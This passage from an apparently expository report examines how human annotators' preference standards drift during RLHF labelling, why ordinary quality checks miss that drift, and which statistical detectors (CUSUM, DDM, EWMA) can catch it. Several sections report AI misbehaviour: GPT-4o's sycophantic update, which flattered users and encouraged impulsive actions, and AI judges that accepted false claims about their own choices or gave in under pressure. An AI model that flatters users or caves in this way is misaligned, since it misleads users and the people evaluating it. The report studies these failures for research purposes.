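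Some of these changes repeat every day. Mou and colleagues also draw on a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which compared each preliminary report with the version reviewed by senior staff. The two versions became less alike as the day went on and partly converged again around midday, with a weaker recovery late in the week. Similarity between reports is not a direct measure of accuracy. A daily cycle like this would largely average out over a month of preference labels if annotators kept working the same hours. If a vendor moved most of the work to late shifts, the late-day effect would become a lasting change in the labels.

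### Standards that change with the work

When people supervise a system that is learning, they may expect more of it as it improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for this in recordings of 50 people who watched software agents learn three simple games. Each person gave a continuous score between −1 and 1 while watching, for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen hypothesized that people reward an agent for exploring at first, but later give the same behavior lower scores because they expect the agent to head for the goal.

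Their evidence is suggestive at best. They converted short stretches of play into numerical descriptions, plotted similar stretches close together and coloured each point by its score. In two of the games, neighbouring points often had very different scores. This shows that people were inconsistent, but the plots don't show when they gave each score. Random noise, slow reactions or a lapse of attention could produce the same pattern.

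Ji and Chen built a method on this idea. They compared scores only within windows of ten consecutive stretches, about five seconds of play, and turned each window into 45 pairwise preferences, counting nearly equal scores as ties. A person who became steadily harsher over ten minutes would judge both stretches in a pair almost equally harshly, so the preference would still hold. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on the raw scores when the feedback was high quality. That result is consistent with drifting standards, but it could also come from the extra training pairs or the filtering of near-ties.

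People can also discover their criteria by applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for language model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some criteria depended on which outputs they had seen. The researchers called this criteria drift.

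This was a small qualitative study, so it gives no rate of change. But the mechanism should apply to preference labelling, particularly in its first weeks. An annotator who has never seen a model invent a reference will not think to check for one. After the first case they may check every time, and their later labels would then include a criterion that the earlier ones lacked, which response shift research calls reconceptualisation.

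### When bad examples become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested what happens to a category when examples of it become scarce. In their first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell steadily, and was 6% from the 351st dot onward.

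The first group judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In another experiment, the researchers made blue dots more common instead, and people used "blue" more narrowly.

The effect also appeared in judgments of faces and research proposals. In an experiment with 48 students, people began to see milder faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare. In another, 84 students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

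Levari and colleagues told some participants in advance that blue dots would become less common, and asked others to judge the same dot the same way throughout. Both groups' standards still shifted. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants reduced the shift but did not eliminate it.

These experiments suggest that annotators asked to flag rude responses may start to flag merely curt ones as each new model is rude less often. The flag rate would then fall more slowly than the actual rate of rude responses, and the developer would underestimate the improvement.

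The experiments used yes-or-no judgments of one item at a time, so applying their results to pairs is an inference. A change in standards would affect choices between pairs by changing how much weight annotators give each quality. Suppose response A is curt but more accurate than B and scores 0.4 higher overall, so annotators choose it 60% of the time. If they begin to treat curtness as a fault that lowers a response's score by 0.6, A scores 0.2 lower than B and its share falls to 45%. If both responses are equally curt, A's share doesn't change.

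### Replications and objections

Other researchers found the colour effect again in two experiments, reported in a 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. They also found that the mix of colours changed how similar people thought two colours were, even when nobody asked them to name a category.

Results for more complex judgments are weaker. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students whether 240 short descriptions of behaviour were signs of mental illness. As clear cases became rare, students applied the label more widely, but the effect was small. The study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

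In 2024, Clearer Thinking's psychology replication project repeated an experiment on whether women judge more bodies to be overweight as thin bodies become common. The original study found a clear shift among 419 participants, while the replication found a much smaller, statistically non-significant shift among 201. The replicators do not consider this strong evidence against the effect, because the design they copied from the original rarely included the in-between bodies that participants were most likely to change their minds about.

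The effect can reverse, which is the most serious objection for anyone predicting annotators' behaviour. In airport screening and similar searches, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare, which means the category narrows. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. Their first experiment, run online, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the 51 participants in the analysis called more of the in-between dots blue, as in the original study. When the program told them after every dot whether they had been right, they called fewer of those in-between dots blue.

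Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more readily, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now mistaken yeses and become more cautious about saying it. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) found that a small neural network trained on correct answers similarly tended to favour the category that had become common.

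Annotators seldom learn the right answer to a preference question, and often there isn't one, so the widening seems more likely in ordinary preference work. But a vendor that scores annotators on test questions and tells them each result could push them the other way. Earlier training may also matter, because in a second experiment with shapes, Lyu and colleagues found no widening among people who had just completed a round with feedback.

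Range-frequency theory, one explanation of the widening, holds that people judge an item by its position between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among recent items. When blue dots are scarce, an in-between dot ranks among the bluest. Albrecht and Spektor describe a 2022 study by Levari in which the widening shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. Including a few thoroughly bad responses in the queue might likewise keep annotators' idea of "bad" from widening, though none of these experiments tested that on AI responses.

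### What exam boards found

Exam boards have reason to care whether raters become harsher, since a pupil's mark should not depend on the day someone read the script. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied 16 raters who scored schoolchildren's writing over seven days. Ten of them differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last.

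Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, analysed marking for England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. They found no significant evidence that raters as a group became harsher or more lenient, but individual raters' severity was unstable over time. Individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so a developer who tracks only the average across all annotators would miss them.

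These results make it less likely that people's standards generally rise steadily and together, as they did on Chatbot Arena. The exam raters had training, a written scheme and only days or weeks in which to change, and the quality of pupils' writing was not improving every month. In those respects, a six-week labelling contract may be more like exam marking than like Chatbot Arena. Users who give feedback for years are closer to the Arena voters.

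### How much of this concerns preference labels

Only the Chatbot Arena study observed people choosing between two AI responses. It found the clearest drift in the verdict that a standard reward model doesn't use, and no overall trend in the choices during 2024. The other studies concern scores, flags, category labels and marks. The evidence for drift applies fairly directly if a developer uses such judgments to decide which responses are acceptable. For choices between responses, it mostly identifies ways the weights might change.

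The flat trend in the Arena choices suggests that voters did not become less decisive overall in 2024. It is weaker evidence that their weights stayed the same, because the figure pools many pairs of models. Suppose the stronger model starts with 67% of the choices in every pair, and is the more accurate model in half the pairs and the warmer one in the other half. If voters come to care more about warmth, its share might fall to 62% where it is more accurate and rise to 72% where it is warmer. The pooled share would remain 67% even though voters were rewarding different things. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that offsetting changes of this kind could go undetected in their data.

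The prompts also differed from vote to vote, so even the check that held the voter and the pair of models fixed did not use the same pair of responses twice. A direct test would have the same annotators judge the same pairs of responses several months apart, and would include enough pairs in which the criteria conflict.

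## Why ordinary quality checks miss the change

Developers seldom ask annotators to repeat comparisons they have already judged. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. The checks developers do run are cheaper and are meant to catch careless work and badly fitted reward models.

Ordinary quality checks can give equally good results before and after a change of standard. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, used a fairly typical set of checks. Three trained annotators rated every response. The researchers removed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other people redo the work. The annotators' accuracy averaged 91% on 210 responses that a more expert team had also rated, and all three annotators agreed 81% of the time across the whole dataset. Developers who train a reward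 model usually also measure its accuracy on labels held back from training.

### Accuracy on held-out labels

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes accuracy as the main measure of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the reference labels. Developers often get the reference labels by setting aside a random part of the collection before training, so these labels come from the same annotators and months as the training labels.

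Suppose annotators choose a thorough response over a brief one 70% of the time in March and 30% of the time in September. A reward model trained on March labels ranks the thorough response first and matches 70% of the held-out March labels. One trained on September labels ranks the brief response first and matches 70% of the held-out September labels. Because the accuracy is the same, it doesn't reveal that the ranking has reversed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn of the same problem with annotators under strain.

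Pooling the two months lowers accuracy on pairs whose labels conflict, because half the labels contradict the other half and no ranking can match more than 50% of them. But if only one pair in ten is affected, overall accuracy falls by two points. In a collection like Meta's for *Llama 2*, where near-ties were already becoming more common, nobody would have had much reason to investigate a drop that small.

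A public benchmark with fixed labels avoids this problem, but its prompts and responses may differ from those the reward model scores while the language model trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that benchmark accuracy may then be misleading. If caution conflicts with accuracy in only a few of the benchmark's pairs, the reward model's score will barely change when annotators start to weigh the two differently.

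### How much corruption accuracy can hide

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much a reward model's accuracy falls when preference labels are corrupted. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the corrupted data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), repeating each run from several random starting points. Wu tested every model on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

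The smaller model's average margin between the chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The table gives results for the smaller model, including the share of test pairs it ranked differently from a model trained on the original labels.

| Training labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Pairs ranked differently |
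|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A little algebra explains why the margin falls so much sooner. If a share p of the labels originally favours response A, swapping a random share s of them changes this to

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

Suppose 80% of labels favor response A (p) and 10% of labels are then randomly swapped (s). The share favoring A (p′) falls to 74%, and the ideal margin falls from 1.39 to 1.05. With s at 30%, p′ is 62% and the margin is 0.49. Labels still favor A in both cases, so a reward model that fits them ranks the pair correctly. Accuracy depends only on which response ranks higher, and random swaps don't change that until they reach half the labels.

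In the first row, 11% of the pairs changed but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, because the changes nearly cancel. About 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Random label swaps only partly simulate drift. They pull every margin towards zero, like the loss of decisiveness in case (b), but they never make annotators favour the other response, as a change in the weights of the criteria can. In Wu's experiment, the reward model's confident correct rankings almost disappeared when 50% of labels were swapped, but its confident errors did not increase. A strong reweighting would probably produce confident errors too, at least by the old standard.

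Another difference is that Wu left the test labels clean, while in a real collection they would change along with the training labels. With random swaps, that would make the problem easier to see. A reward model that matches 66% of clean labels matches only 62.8% if a tenth of the test labels are also swapped. A consistent change of standard would be harder to see, as in the example of March and September, because the reward model learns the new standard and is then tested on labels that follow it.

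Wu also corrupted particular kinds of pairs, which is somewhat closer to a reweighting. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently after the small-margin swap and 23% after the large-margin swap. A small change in weights reverses the close pairs first, so the amount of corruption may matter less than which pairs it affects.

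### Scores that rise while quality does not

Wu used best-of-N selection to test how a corrupted reward model would affect a language model's answers. In this method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick from them with N up to 64, and graded the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels.

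With clean labels, selection raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%, where choosing by score was no better than choosing at random. But each corrupted reward model's score for its own pick kept rising with N. This happens whatever the scores measure, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watched only that score would have seen steady improvement.

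The benefit disappeared completely at a corruption level where accuracy had also fallen to chance, so an accuracy check would have caught the problem. The partial loss at lower corruption rates is more worrying. Because a reward model graded the answers, the experiment shows that they departed from the standard set by the clean labels, but not how much worse people would have found them. Wu also did not run full reinforcement learning.

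### Tests that did find the corruption

McNemar's test could detect the corruption. It compares two reward models on the same pairs and counts the pairs that only one of them gets right. If the models are equally good, each should be the only correct one about equally often. In Wu's comparisons of a clean and a corrupted model, the test detected 10% corruption in 64% of cases and higher rates of corruption every time.

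The rough figures above show how the comparison can detect such a small loss. Only the clean model would be right on about 520 of the 8,552 test pairs, and only the corrupted model on about 445. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 75 tries. A test that used five training runs each on clean and corrupted data clearly detected even the 10% corruption.

These tests require either a reward model trained on labels known to be clean or several trained models to compare, and developers ordinarily have neither. But a developer who has kept labels from before the suspected change separate can use them as the reference for detecting drift, even if they contain some errors.

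### Agreement between annotators

Agreement measures whether annotators make the same choices as each other, which they can go on doing while they all move. Suppose each annotator independently chooses response A with probability p. Two annotators agree if both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If annotators independently prefer the first response in a pair with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% whether p is 70% or 30%. If all the annotators switch from 70% to 30% between two batches, agreement on that pair doesn't change. If they switch one at a time, agreement falls to 50% halfway through and then returns to 58%. When one pair in ten is affected, agreement across the whole dataset dips by 0.8 points.

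Agreement on preferences can be low even before the data changes, which makes a small drop harder to notice. Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants matched the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time.

Checking agreement between people detects drift better when only one person drifts. In *Good role models?*, a video study of parents' toothbrushing, trained observers recorded which surfaces people brushed and with what movements. All of them had reached high agreement in calibration. Later, a second observer recoded ten random videos without seeing the first results, and the comparison revealed that the person coding brushing movements had drifted. The comparison would have revealed much less if both observers had drifted in the same direction.

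Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain how a shared change could enter preference data. Let p₀ be the usual chance that annotators choose a certain response, and suppose that a share f of the labels comes from annotators in a changed state, such as prolonged strain, which raises this chance by δ. The average over all labels is

(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

Independent deviations in both directions average out, as mentioned earlier, but the shift fδ stays the same however many labels the developer collects.

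In one of the paper's illustrations, a fifth of the labels are affected, and the win rate among them shifts by 15 percentage points. A response that would have won 50% of the time then wins 53%, and the fitted margin rises from zero to 0.12. Training a language model against the reward can magnify this small change. At the optimum of training, it multiplies the odds of the model writing that response instead of the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting version. When λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

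Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators, each giving one label, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group. Those 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% share therefore rises from 1.6 points to about 7, so a three-point shift that would have been borderline detectable can no longer be distinguished from sampling noise.

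Nobody has measured that correlation among preference annotators, and the values of f and δ are also invented for illustration. The paper's hypothesis is that strained annotators come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that this preference strengthens the longer they are exposed to distressing material. But most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and testing the hypothesis directly would require companies' internal records.

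The paper proposes a pilot study that would measure emotional style in the answers of public models. The pilot could show that the measures work, but not that annotators' states caused anything. The hypothesis would lose support if labels were stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes.

### Attention checks and gold questions

An attention check might pair a sensible answer with gibberish. The sensible answer is better on every criterion, so annotators will still choose it even if they start weighing the criteria differently.

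Passing quality checks doesn't guarantee consistent judgement on the rest of the work. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items. In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports discarding 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other odd behaviour. It also reports that when ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days, they chose the same response as before 68% of the time.

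A 68% repeat rate is not necessarily a sign of changing standards. Leaving ties aside, someone with a fixed 80% chance of choosing one response would repeat their choice 68% of the time. But that much noise can hide a slow change, even in a study that screens its data.

Screening annotators for consistency can even cause the change it is meant to prevent. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If a developer introduced such a filter halfway through data collection, the labels would become harsher from then on, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

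Gold questions, which experts have already answered for the developer, are more useful because they can include difficult cases, but there are usually too few of them. At 91% accuracy on 210 items, as in *Play Favorites*, the standard error is about two points. Suppose accuracy conflicts with warmth in 21 of the items, and a change of standard lowers the annotators' score on those from 91% to 60%. The overall score falls by about three points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. The change would be much clearer in the 21 items alone, but someone would have to know in advance which conflict to look for. And if the experts' standards drift along with the annotators', the score may not fall at all.

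### Annotators' written reasons

Some developers ask annotators to explain their choices, which ought to reveal a new criterion. Wu used choice blindness, a method from psychology, to test how closely such explanations follow the choices. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps and often explained in detail why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected.

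Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better response in each. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice, and asked why they had chosen it. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants had no label to go by and could not compare the two responses side by side.

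The 50 participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval: 86% to 94%), and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. The reasons they wrote after an unnoticed swap were about as long as their other reasons and took about as much time to write. One participant had chosen a response that explained why the planet Venus is associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

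Wu sorted the reasons given after swaps by what they described:

| Content of the reason | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen response | 9% |
| Described the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

The second row shows that people's reasons carry some information about their original choice, even when they don't mention a swap, so a developer who counted how often people cite caution might notice a rise. But "Good response. I like it" would fit any standard, and a fifth of the reasons were defenses of a response the person had just rejected. Wu also cites an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people strongly preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but none gave position as a reason.

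The experiment shows that a fluent, sensible reason is weak evidence that the label beside it records what the annotator preferred. It doesn't measure how often ordinary preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after people had chosen. The participants were not professional annotators, and professional annotation tools often keep both responses on the screen, which should make a swap easier to notice. Language models did most of the sorting of reasons, with some manual checking.

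Replacing people with AI judges does not reliably solve this. Wu had fifteen language models choose between responses, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Some relied on their own written reasoning to detect the error. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had first given only its choice, without written reasoning, although six models did well either way. Models gave in far more often when the experimenter named their choice correctly but openly urged them to reconsider, with the median model giving in 91.4% of the time. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

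### A scoring error that people found by reading

UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which an AI model, not human annotators, scored responses and wrote critiques of them. Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, found an error in it while preparing to train a model in 2023. Its staff sorted the examples by score and read some of the top ones. Several bad responses had the highest possible score, 10, alongside extremely negative critiques, so a 10 meant "excellent" in some rows and nearly the opposite in others.

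Argilla's staff soon found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000. They reported the bug to the dataset's developers, according to the model card for *notus-7b-v1*, the model they went on to train. For their own training, they replaced the overall score with the average of four ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. This changed the preferred response in about half of the examples. Much of that change must come from the new scoring rule, since Argilla applied it to every example and not only the faulty ones, though Wu attributes the figure to the bug.

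Benchmark results barely revealed the problem. An earlier model, Zephyr, was trained on the original scores, and Argilla says its own model differed only in the preference data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Argilla's model 7.30. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, Zephyr scored 90.6% and Argilla's model 91.4%. The error was a software fault, not gradual drift, but the scores in the dataset still looked valid even though their meaning had changed. It was discovered because someone read the critiques.

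### A new source of feedback at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

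This was a change in the source of feedback, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its annotators' standards had changed. The new feedback came from other people, who rated one answer at a time instead of choosing between two. OpenAI's checks still missed the problem. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. That user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem with those ratings.

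## Detectors that add up evidence label by label

A detector can compare each new label with a fixed prediction as soon as the label arrives, whereas most quality checks wait for a finished batch. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on labels from March and never updates it. This frozen reward model predicts which response annotators will choose. The detector records a 1 if the new label contradicts the prediction and a 0 if it agrees. At first, 30% of labels contradict the prediction, because people's choices are noisy and the reward model is imperfect. Then the annotators' standard changes, and the rate rises to 36%.

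That rise is hard to see in a small batch. Among 100 labels, the expected number of contradictions goes from 30 to 36, but chance alone typically moves the count by four or five. The oldest control charts, named after Walter Shewhart, test each batch separately and raise an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means at least 44 contradictions. Before the change, this produces a false alarm about once every 47,000 labels. After the change, the chart still takes about 1,650 labels on average to raise an alarm, because it doesn't use earlier batches that came close to the limit.

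### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. The university lecture slides *SPC slides 7* recommend it for shifts that are small but persistent. The total S starts at zero, and each label x changes it to

S = max(0, S + x − 0.30 − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Here 0.30 is the baseline rate, and k is an allowance that makes S tend to fall as long as nothing has changed. A common choice for k is half the shift the developer wants to detect, or 0.03 here. Each contradiction then adds 0.67 to S, and each agreement subtracts 0.33. If S is at zero and the next four labels are 1, 0, 0 and 0, it goes to 0.67, 0.34, 0.01 and back to zero. On average, S loses 0.03 per label at the old rate and gains 0.03 per label at the new one. Because S can't go below zero, a long stable period doesn't build up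 a deficit that later evidence would have to offset.

Treating S as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with the same average and variance, gives simple formulas for both kinds of error. The variance of a single label is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. With a = 2kh/0.21,

labels between false alarms ≈ 0.21 × (e^a − 1 − a) / (2k²)

detection delay ≈ 0.21 × (e^(−a) − 1 + a) / (2k²)

For h = 20, a is 5.71 and e^a is about 303. That gives about 35,000 labels between false alarms and a delay of about 550 labels, assuming S is at zero when the change happens. Other thresholds give:

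| Threshold h | Labels between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 220 |
| 20 | 35,000 | 550 |
| 30 | 610,000 | 880 |
| 40 | 10.7 million | 1,220 |

Raising the threshold by 10 adds about 330 labels to the delay but makes false alarms roughly 20 times rarer. At the pace of Meta's last weekly batch for *Llama 2*, a threshold of 20 would produce about seven false alarms a week, and a threshold of 40 about one every 43 weeks. The higher threshold is clearly the better choice at that pace, since its delay of 1,220 labels lasts under an hour. A small project that collects 500 labels a week would wait more than two weeks for the same alarm.

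A CUSUM with k = 0.03 and h = 20 also detects other rises, but the delay depends on their size. If the rate jumps to 45%, the delay is only about 160 labels. If it rises to just 33%, the total has no tendency to climb, so it reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations, which takes about 1,800 labels on average.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that when the rates before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average time between false alarms. The optimal version weighs each label by how much more likely it is at the new rate than at the old one. A contradiction is 0.36/0.30 = 1.2 times as likely, and an agreement is 0.64/0.70 ≈ 0.914 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios give steps of +0.182 and −0.090. These are in almost the same two-to-one ratio as the simple rule's steps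 of +0.67 and −0.33, so the simple rule is very nearly optimal for this example.

### Page-Hinkley

The Page-Hinkley test is the same as CUSUM except that it doesn't need the baseline in advance. It replaces 0.30 with the average of all labels so far, adds up each label's deviation from that average minus an allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum has climbed far enough above its lowest point. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017) describes both tests as sensitive to their settings, which trade false alarms against missed changes.

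The new labels gradually raise the moving average, which delays detection. With the same allowance and threshold as before, and after 2,000 stable labels, Page-Hinkley needs about 800 labels to detect the rise to 36%, compared with 550 for CUSUM. After only 500 stable labels, the average catches up so quickly that the sum is expected to climb by less than 6, far short of the threshold of 20. If the standard changes early in a collection, the test may well never raise an alarm.

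### DDM

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, is a standard detector in research on data streams. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for a program that keeps learning from examples. Its error rate should fall or level off as it learns, so a clear rise suggests that the data has changed. After i labels, DDM calculates the overall error rate p and its standard deviation

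s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM records the values of p and s at the point where p + s was lowest. If p + s later rises to the recorded p plus twice the recorded standard deviation s, DDM issues a warning and starts saving the examples that follow. At three times the recorded s, it declares drift, and the program retrains on the saved examples. If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

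In the running example, a contradiction counts as an error. After 2,000 stable labels, p is about 0.30 and s is 0.0102, so the drift level is 0.30 + 3 × 0.0102 = 0.3307. Even if every new label follows the 36% rate, the overall average rises slowly, because it still includes the 2,000 old labels. After 1,200 more labels it is

(600 + 432) / 3,200 = 0.3225

The standard deviation is now 0.0083, which brings p + s to 0.3308, just over the drift level. The warning comes earlier, after about 460 labels. These figures ignore random variation, but they show why DDM takes about twice as long as CUSUM with a threshold of 20.

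DDM reacts more slowly after a longer stable period. The extra labels lower the recorded standard deviation, which speeds up detection, but they also add more old labels to the average, which slows it down by more. DDM needs about 2,500 labels to react after 20,000 stable ones and about 7,100 after 200,000.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on datasets with 1,000 examples per concept. Most of the sudden changes reversed the classification, which is much easier to detect than a change of six percentage points. Retraining after each alarm cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9% on one of these datasets. On census data from a single point in time, DDM correctly raised no alarm.

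### EDDM, RDDM and EWMA

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) is designed to catch gradual changes sooner by measuring the distance between errors. In the running example, the average distance from one contradiction to the next falls from 3.3 labels to 2.8. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average distance and divides the result by its highest value so far. According to Khan and Sadaoui, the recommended settings signal a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and drift when it falls below 0.90.

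EDDM's fixed ratios don't account for how little data the early values are based on. At a steady 30% contradiction rate, the tracked quantity should settle at about 8.9, but after only a few dozen contradictions it can easily exceed 9.9 by chance. When it then returns to 8.9, the ratio falls to 0.90, and EDDM can declare drift although nothing has changed. Pesaranghader and colleagues warn of frequent early alarms when errors are close together. With preference labels they always are, because even a good reward model is often contradicted.

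The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) shortens DDM's long memory by discarding old labels when a stable period or a warning has lasted a long time, then recalculating its statistics from recent ones. It keeps DDM's two- and three-deviation levels. If it kept only the last 2,000 labels of a long stable period, its delay would stay near 1,200 labels instead of growing. The drawback is more false alarms, which Pesaranghader and colleagues report from the method's original evaluation. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) also observed them in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*. Discarding old labels also lets a slow enough drift become part of the baseline.

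The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) traces to Roberts in 1959, fades old labels out gradually. The chart updates an average Z with each label:

Z = (1 − λ) × previous Z + λx

A larger λ gives recent labels more weight. The chart raises an alarm when Z is more than L standard deviations above the baseline. After the first few labels, the standard deviation of Z is √(0.21 × λ/(2 − λ)). Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, adapted the chart to streams of errors with an unknown baseline, which they estimate with the unweighted average of all labels so far. They also worked out in advance which L gives a chosen rate of false alarms at each baseline. Alarms are hard to interpret if that rate is unknown. In their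 example, five alarms in 500 observations could all be false if the detector produces one false alarm per 100.

They recommend λ = 0.2, which suits large changes like the reversed classes in their tests but not small ones. In the running example, the standard deviation of Z is then 0.153, more than twice the shift of 0.06. For one false alarm per 1,000 labels, their formula gives an alarm level of about 0.75. If Z starts at 0.30, five contradictions in a row are enough to reach that level. Such runs are only about 2.5 times as common at a 36% contradiction rate as at 30%, so the alarm would take very roughly 400 labels, while a CUSUM with the same false alarm rate would take about 180.

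With λ = 0.01 the shift is nearly two standard deviations and much easier to detect, but the chart responds more slowly to a large sudden change. A well-chosen λ can make EWMA about as powerful as CUSUM for detecting a shift in the mean of normally distributed data, a result that *Optimal Design and Analysis* credits to Lucas and Saccucci. But default settings from other fields can be badly wrong for preference labels. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) cites typical targets of one false alarm per 200 to 370 observations. At the pace of Meta's last batch, even one per 370 would mean more than 670 false alarms a week.

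### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A simpler plan is to run an ordinary significance test on each weekly batch and investigate whenever the p-value is below 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so over 14 batches, as in Meta's collection, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Over a year of weekly tests, it is 93%.

Testing all the labels so far, instead of only the latest batch, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them. Ten evenly spaced tests on a growing dataset, each with a p-value threshold of 0.05, give about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and if the testing never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain. The threshold limits the risk to 5% only for a single test chosen in advance, and every further test is another chance for the p-value to fall below it. DDM has the same weakness. Gama and colleagues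 describe three standard deviations as a 99% confidence level, but that figure applies to a single check, and DDM checks after every label.

A developer could use a stricter significance level for each test, but would have to decide in advance how many tests to run. Sequentially valid tests avoid this because their guarantee covers all the checks together, so the developer can look at the results after each label and stop at any time.

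### E-detectors

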